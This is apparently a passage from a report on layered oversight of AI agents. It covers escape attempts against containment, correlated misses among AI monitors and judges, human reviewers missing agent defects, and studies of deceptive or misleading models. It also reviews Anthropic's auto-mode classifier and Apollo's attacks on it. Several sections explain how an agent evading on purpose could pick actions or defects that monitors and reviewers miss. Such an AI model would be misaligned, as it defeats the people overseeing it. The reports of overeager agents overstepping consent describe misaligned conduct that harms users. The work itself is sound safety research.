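But the formula for boundaries also assumes that attempts are independent, and here the assumption is too pessimistic. A boundary may have no flaw that the agent can find. If there is an even chance of that, no number of attempts will raise the agent's chance of success above 50%. Repeating a failed attempt against an unchanged boundary is also useless, and copies of one model may often repeat each other's attempts.

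Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, explains why defenders can't count on finding the flaws first. Anderson imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to turn up on average. An attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and a defender for 10 million. On those figures the attacker finds about one bug a year and the defender about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among the defender's 10,000 is only 1%. (Anderson's own text has 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't match the stated hours. The argument survives either way.)

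Anderson considers three possible solutions to this problem. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, though an attacker could make up for that with a hundred helpers. Second, a single repair may remove a whole class of bugs. Third, the builders can make the security-critical part small enough to find every bug in it, which is also the idea behind the reference monitor. Anderson doubts that software companies would do this, because it makes work harder for the developers they want to attract.

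AI developers may have another advantage. Anderson's argument depends on different testers finding different bugs, but a developer can have the agent's own model search the sandbox for flaws. That model will probably look in the same places as the agent, so the two searches should overlap by far more than 1%.

Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to reducing defense to a hunt for vulnerabilities. Sandboxing can force an attacker to chain several flaws together, and detection limits how long a successful attacker has. The arithmetic supports Gaynor, but the chain protects much less without detection. If two walls each have *q* = 0.001, an agent that had to get through both in a single attempt would have a one in a million chance. But an agent that has passed the inner wall can usually stay there while it works on the outer one, so it needs about 2,000 attempts on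 average, only twice as many as for one wall.

Detection reduces the danger from repeated attempts because it can end them. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and that somebody notices each failed attempt with probability *a* and shuts the agent down. The chance that the agent breaks through before anyone notices is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*). With *q* = 0.001 and one failed attempt in 100 noticed, the agent succeeds about 9% of the time. With no detection and unlimited attempts, it would succeed eventually. A monitor that missed 99% of failed escapes would therefore still remove most of the danger from a patient agent, unless the agent could tell which attempts the monitor would miss.

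### Two safeguards on the same action

If either of two safeguards can stop an action, and their misses are independent, their miss rates multiply. Two monitors that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. In the running example, one harmful action would get past both monitors every ten days, instead of one every day with a single monitor.

In triage, the reviewer sees only what the monitor has flagged, so a harmful action gets through if either one misses it, even though people often describe the arrangement as two layers of defense. If the reviewers miss 10% of the harmful alerts they read, the combination stops 8.1 of the ten harmful actions, a miss rate of 19%. The reviewers keep the company from wrongly blocking 4,000 actions a day, but they also let through a few more harmful ones.

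A second monitor can reduce the number of harmful actions the reviewers find. Its false alarms bring the total to nearly 8,000 alerts a day, and 20 people can read only half of them. If they read a random half, they would find about five harmful actions instead of nine. They could still find about nine by starting with the actions that both monitors flagged, but only if the monitors' false alarms are independent too.

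Independent failures are hard to achieve. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) first explained why, for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Littlewood and colleagues explain the Eckhardt and Lee model in terms of an input's difficulty, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Even if two programs fail independently on each input, they can fail together more often overall than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate, plus the variance of the difficulty.

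The same formula applies to monitors. Suppose that eight of the ten harmful actions are easy to recognize and a monitor misses each with probability 2.5%, while the other two are hard and it misses each with probability 40%. Its average miss rate is 10%, as before. If two such monitors err independently on each action, the chance that both miss a harmful action is 0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4², or 3.25%. That is more than three times the 1% given by multiplying their average miss rates, because both monitors have difficulty with the same two actions.

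If an agent evading on purpose can tell which actions are hard to recognize and takes only those, each monitor's miss rate rises from 10% on the mixed sample to 40%, and the chance that both monitors miss an action rises from 3.25% to 16%.

The theory also shows that building safeguards by different methods can reduce shared failures. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs built by different methods, where an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be small or even negative. If it is negative, two safeguards miss the same action less often than they would if their failures were independent.

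### Programs written apart

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of independence. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program side by side and combining their answers by vote, hoping that separate programmers would make separate mistakes. Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each of the 27 finished versions first had to pass its own set of 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

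Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. The shared faults tended to be subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing removes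 the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leaves the ones that people naturally share.

The programs were short and mostly written by inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment refutes the assumption that programs fail independently, at least for this problem, but it doesn't show that redundancy is useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that systems in which three of the programs voted were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some trios, however, were considerably worse than the better single programs, so a buyer of a single system couldn't rely on the average.

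*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming by making it less expensive to produce many versions of a program. But the AI models writing these versions may have more in common with each other than Knight and Leveson's students did.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two studies from 2025 looked for shared errors among language models. One, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's, called Helm. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if they had guessed at random among the wrong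 options. Models from the same company agreed more, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

This measure covers only the cases in which both models are wrong, not how common those cases are, so it isn't the joint miss rate of two monitors. Kim and colleagues' test of models as judges is closer to monitoring. When a judge graded answers without an answer key, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A monitor checking an agent's code could fail in the same way, approving a flawed change because it shares the agent's misunderstanding, even if the agent isn't trying to evade it.

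Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how similar models are that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. On their scale, zero means no more agreement than independent models would have, and one means complete agreement.

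Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions, again without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate study of 130 models, which compared only models from different developers, the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

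Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations and that their similarity measure rests on multiple-choice tests. They found that harder questions explained little of the trend. The trend is still a concern for plans to keep up with stronger agents by using stronger monitors, because monitors may become less independent as they become more accurate.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten small open-weight judges (five models, each with two kinds of prompt) had an average error correlation of 0.21. By a standard formula, *n* judges with average correlation *ρ* carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so these ten carried as much as about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges, GPT-5.6-sol,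 Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using different providers barely helped, since frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with one another.

If two monitors in the running example had that correlation of 0.56 in their misses, they would both miss about 6% of harmful actions, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Adding the second monitor would reduce the harmful actions that get past monitoring from one a day to 0.6, instead of to 0.1. Frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, which would lower the joint miss rate to 1.6% if each monitor still missed 10%. That assumption probably wouldn't hold, because the open-weight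 judges were much less accurate. Judging which of two responses is better is also a different task from spotting a harmful action, so these figures only illustrate how quickly correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer.

Models' errors are also highly correlated on other kinds of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and their average errors on each question were correlated at about 0.65 by robust measures. Errors were not detectably more similar between models from the same family than between other models.

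With three or more safeguards, even accurate correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose that three monitors each miss half of all harmful actions, and any two of them both miss a quarter, exactly as independence predicts. Each pair could miss a different quarter of the actions, which the third monitor catches, while all three catch the remaining quarter, so that nothing gets past all of them. But the same figures also fit a case where all three miss the same quarter of the actions and exactly one misses each of the others, so 25% get past them all.

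In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves this point in general and measures it on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics set, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it rests on only 17 problems. No method of choosing among the models' answers, including voting or better routing of questions, could have got those problems right.

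### Looking for layers that fail differently

These results are a reason not to stack similar monitors, and a fairly good reason to combine monitors with human review and containment. A containment boundary doesn't interpret what the agent does, and human reviewers know the business, so neither should fail in quite the same cases as a monitor. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), applies the theory of difficulty to such combinations and finds that the result depends on how well the techniques' strengths complement each other. A mediocre reviewer who catches what the monitor misses can be worth more than an excellent one who catches the same things as the monitor. Researchers have now measured how much the catches of people and a classifier overlap.

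When failures are rare enough, testing can't establish how independent they are. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The company in the example has a milder form of this problem. If its two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions and are independent, they both miss one harmful action every ten days, and the company can count those actions only if someone discovers them in some way other than the two safeguards.

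Different safeguards can still fail for the same reason. An agent that knows about both safeguards can look for actions that get past both, and the monitor and the reviewer may both see the agent's own account of its work. An operator's mistake can also affect several safeguards. Suppose that whoever at PocketOS believed the token had narrow permissions had also written the monitor's instructions and answered the approval prompts. The boundary, the monitor and the reviewer would all have depended on the same false belief.

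## Experiments on people who oversee AI agents

Most of the arithmetic about the 20 reviewers was based on the assumption that they recognize harm whenever they read it. In two user studies from 2026 that tested this assumption, people checked an agent's work and missed about half of the faults, even though neither agent was trying to fool anyone.

### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent about it. They had to get the code through automatic checks before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions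 warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results, so they missed 61%.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed by | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Build class attendance lists | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
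| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75%, but their confidence hardly varied. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5. An employer couldn't have used these ratings to decide which approvals to check again.

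In 65 of the 71 misses, the participant did more than the compulsory checks, so laziness doesn't explain them. But the extra checks often couldn't have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. A useful test had to be specific. In the billing task, the code ignored refunds but would have handled a cancelled charge correctly. Only a test like a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, would have exposed the defect.

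In 34 of the 43 failures, participants were active but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. In five others they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant, and in four they recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants in general never produced the evidence, which is slightly overstated, since participants did so in 35 of the 71 cases. A rule requiring reviewers to test the code would have changed little, because nearly all of them were already testing something.

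A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks. If the drop is real, people reviewing an agent that is usually right would probably miss more of its silent defects.

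### A clearer interface

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether reviewers do better with a record that is easier to read. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, browses the web and leaves a trace, a step-by-step account of its actions with screenshots.

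In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared different summaries of the trace. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because each summary was tested on different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers usually said they did so because the process looked reasonable. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers described much the same habit in code review.

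For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the supporting screenshots, and compared it with the original. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) to 77.1% (37 of 48). Both extra correct judgments came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a miss rate of 46%.

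People who found an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements were the cause. The marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a check mark. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, it's hard to see how a tidier display of the agent's account could replace evidence from another source.

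### Why attentive people miss things

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. This decline in vigilance may not apply fully to people who review agents, because Mackworth's signals vanished at once, while an agent's action stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for X-rays, which radiologists can study for as long as they like.

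People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even in still images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. Cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to a summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

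*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people could tell targets from distractors about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a rare one. This shift was large, but smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Telling people after every image whether they had been right made the shift larger, probably because the feedback usually confirmed that they had been right to report nothing. Reviewers of agents seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them.

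Most of these experiments used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, but harmful actions by agents may be far rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

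In the example with a million actions a day, real cases made up only about 0.22% of the alerts. Reading a log is different from spotting a knife in a suitcase, so the game's percentages shouldn't be applied to agents. But if reviewers of agent logs also miss a larger share of harmful actions when those actions are rarer, a monitor with fewer false alarms would give them less to read and help them recognize more of the harm in it. Reviewers who read actions at random would catch an even smaller share of the harm than the share of actions they read, since only one in 100,000 of those actions is harmful.

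*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection, and it also caused more false alarms. An employer could try something similar by planting known harmful actions in the review queue. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen every image.

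People also check a machine less once they trust it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found over-trust among experts as well as novices. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they examined the AI's work at first but stopped once they knew it was doing a good job. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging AI output, in which it was hard to give useful help to judges who knew that the AI was usually right.

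When an agent makes fewer mistakes, human reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them, because the mistakes are rarer and the reviewers have more reason to trust the agent.

### When the output is meant to mislead

People also struggle to catch one another's lies, doing only slightly better than chance in the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed in 2006. Researchers have since asked whether people do any better with AI.

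The best-known experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong output more convincing. On the passages, reviewers approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it; in another version of the training, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Reviewers kept up their effort, using all of their time on the passages and slightly more time on the programs than before training.

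*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the earlier study's code and reports that the training software had cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88% of examples the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The program that stood in for human raters during training wasn't given the passage either. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three setups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't retest the other two setups or repeat the human study.

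Wen and colleagues replied, in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that training software commonly cuts off long text and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That fairly describes some training, but it's a much weaker claim than the original one. The reviewers did approve more wrong answers, but the experiment can't show that ordinary, competent training produces models that mislead people.

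Newer experiments mostly use models told to deceive instead of waiting for models to learn it. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) offered the Italian public an online detective game for three days. Players asked each of two AI agents up to four questions about an incident, then shut down the one they thought was lying. The deceptive agent was allowed to lie but didn't have to. Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed games (56.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Asking more questions didn't clearly help. A simple rule applied to the wording of the agents' answers identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time.

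This seems to favor automated checks over people, although the deceptive agent had no information about the rule and wasn't trying to evade it, and the players were members of the public in a short game.

Reviewers can also reject correct advice from a good detector. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect deception with advice from an AI. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.90 alone, and people with its advice scored 0.76. People with advice from a poor AI scored 0.57, so the good advice helped, but people rejected too much of it. Reviewers who behaved this way in triage would dismiss some of the monitor's real alerts.

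*The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested something closer to an agent's report on its own work. Ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged, from the text alone, whether an AI had followed its instructions about how to work or had only claimed to. Their agreement was barely above chance, and a majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses. This is weak evidence, because the study was small and its single author deliberately made the task difficult.

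### Experts with time, context and tools

A defender of human review can reply that these experiments don't resemble good practice, since nobody would put a hurried student in charge of a production system. A senior engineer who knows the business, has an afternoon for the review and can query the database ought to do much better.

Some evidence supports this reply. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference, so the advantage came from programming skill rather than familiarity with the tool. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference doesn't prove that more time would help everyone, because people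 who suspect a fault spend longer looking for it.

Practice with feedback looks promising too. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second round. They chose better tests and read the results more accurately. (Part of the gain may come from having learned that the study contained traps.)

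Specialists can also find things that a model has been trained to hide. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a concealed objective, and most of them found it. But these researchers were studying one model, and a company can't assemble a team for every action its agents take.

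Expertise does less to prevent errors that arise because targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how much rare targets shifted their judgment. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers inserted 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

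Expertise also does not guarantee protection when someone has tampered with the tool. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) studied developers who received insecure code from sabotaged AI assistants, and its results held regardless of how much the developers knew about security.

Experts asked to oversee an AI may also redo its work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), subject experts assigned to oversee an AI that graded student tests mostly began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results. This is probably the most reliable form of review, but it takes up all the time the AI was meant to save.

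So the reply is strongest for a few important decisions with a clear standard of correctness, made by someone who knows what to test and can get evidence without going through the agent. Releasing new billing software is a good example, since an accountant would think to test refunds. The reply is weak for a long queue of routine approvals, where an expert sees few real faults and has little time for each approval, and much of what they read is the agent's own description of its work.

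### Short sessions and fixed defects

Experiments on agent oversight have been small, except for a comparison of people and AI monitors on dangerous actions, which involved 1,053 testers. The experiments have also been short. Each of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour, too little time for anyone to lose skills or form the approval habits that come with daily use.

These results may understate or overstate how well real reviewers would do. Participants had little at stake, and one in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they would have checked more carefully if the task had mattered. But two thirds of the tasks in that study and half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study were faulty. Real reviewers meet harmful actions far less often, and research on rare targets suggests that they would miss a larger share of them.

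The larger gap is that *Looks Fine to Me* didn't test evasion. It chose the silent defects in advance, so the agent didn't tailor them to the reviewer. Participants fixed 39% of the defects on average, but only one in 12 fixed the code that merged back-to-back classes. If an agent could tell which defects people overlook and introduced only those, people would catch closer to 8% of them than 39%.

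The experiments therefore neither support nor refute the idea that human review is harder to evade than AI monitoring. None of them tested the same agent against both an AI monitor and a human reviewer who could check its work independently. In *RogueAI*, the players had only the agents' answers to judge from.

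## People and AI monitors tested on dangerous actions

Anthropic has tested people and an AI monitor on the same dangerous commands, and the monitor did far better. The monitor is a classifier used in auto mode, a setting in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, the classifier decides whether to allow or block an action instead.

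### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

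The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The miss rates were therefore about 86% for people and 11% for the classifier. The sampling margin of error for the human figure is about two percentage points either way.

Some of the 143 refusals may have had nothing to do with the danger. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and at that rate about 32 of the 1,053 testers would have refused whatever the prompt contained.

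People also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two percentages describe different people. A tester who clicks "approve" without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than a careful one. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the late cases may have included a larger share of careless testers, and fatigue would explain less of the drop.

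The study is more realistic in one way than the smaller experiments on overseeing agents, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones.

### What people added to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. It follows that the classifier and the testers both stopped 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and that 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110 got past both.

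| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all commands. Adding a tester to the classifier would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. All 1,053 testers had to answer permission prompts to catch those six extra commands.

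The commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch, but the effect is small. If the classifier and the testers had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, and about 100 would have got past both instead of 110. The correlation between the two sets of misses is about 0.09, far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among frontier AI judges.

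So the second look added little mainly because the testers caught few dangerous commands. A reviewer who stopped half of all dangerous commands, and whose misses were independent of the classifier's, would have halved the miss rate to 5.5%. Combining people with monitors could therefore still help in theory, provided the people do more than click through prompts.

All of this assumes that either safeguard can stop a command on its own. In auto mode, a blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed, but it may ask the user to approve the command. If users answered these requests as the testers answered ordinary prompts, they would approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands, or 85%, and undo most of the protection. They would probably be more careful, because the request is unusual and follows a block, but the study didn't test this.

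### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that many actions never reach the classifier. The agent may freely read and search files, and it may edit files inside the project folder, where the user can inspect the changes afterward. The classifier examines actions that could do more damage, such as shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

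It works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to "err on the side of blocking." If it allows the action, the action goes ahead. If it flags the action, the second stage considers the same material and reasons in writing before it decides, to remove false alarms. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning on only a minority of them.

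The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results that the agent's tools return, because planted instructions usually arrive through them.

This partly solves the problem of a monitor judging evidence that the agent helps to write, although the agent still writes the command.

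Withholding information from the classifier also has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or guessed it, and the job may belong to a colleague. When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases of agents overstepping. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

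Auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, the program ends. This limits what an agent can gain by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has an 11% chance of getting through, an agent with ten attempts succeeds at least once 69% of the time. Stopping it after three failures in a row lowers that to 30%, which is still high.

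### Errors on real actions

In March, Anthropic reported how each stage performed on three sets of actions.

| Actions | What the rate measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overeager behavior | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

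Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would block 850 and the full system would block 40. But the full system misses more than twice as many of the real overeager actions. If Anthropic had accepted more interruptions, it could have published a miss rate of 6.6% for much the same classifier.

The 52 overeager cases are the most useful of the three sets for judging mistakes, because an agent really attempted each action while trying to help. But the set is small, so a miss rate of 17% is only about nine cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

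Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone or something flagged it later, so the set could not include dangerous actions that went unnoticed. This matters more than the number of cases. It probably makes the miss rate look somewhat too low for honest mistakes. The problem is much worse for strategic evasion, because an agent that evaded successfully would have left no case to test.

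In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, but the classifier may treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no change that did more good than harm.

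Users should be better than the classifier at judging whether they consented to an action, because they know what they meant. That knowledge only helps if they read the prompt, but a user who reads it closely may well beat the classifier. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

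The classifier's miss rates of 17% in March and 11% in August come from different kinds of cases. The August commands were clearly dangerous, while many of the March cases depended on what a user had authorized. The drop therefore isn't evidence that the classifier improved, although Anthropic did strengthen it in between. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode with harder cases, in which the user's request leaves the target or the scope unclear.

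### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier. According to Anthropic, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. It gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private.

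Apollo tested the new version of the classifier on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The second set makes this a better test than most, because Anthropic couldn't just patch the attacks in it. The combined figure of 7% is less impressive, since it includes the attacks Anthropic studied while making the repairs. The 2% is also a warning that a change that closes some gaps in a monitor can open others.

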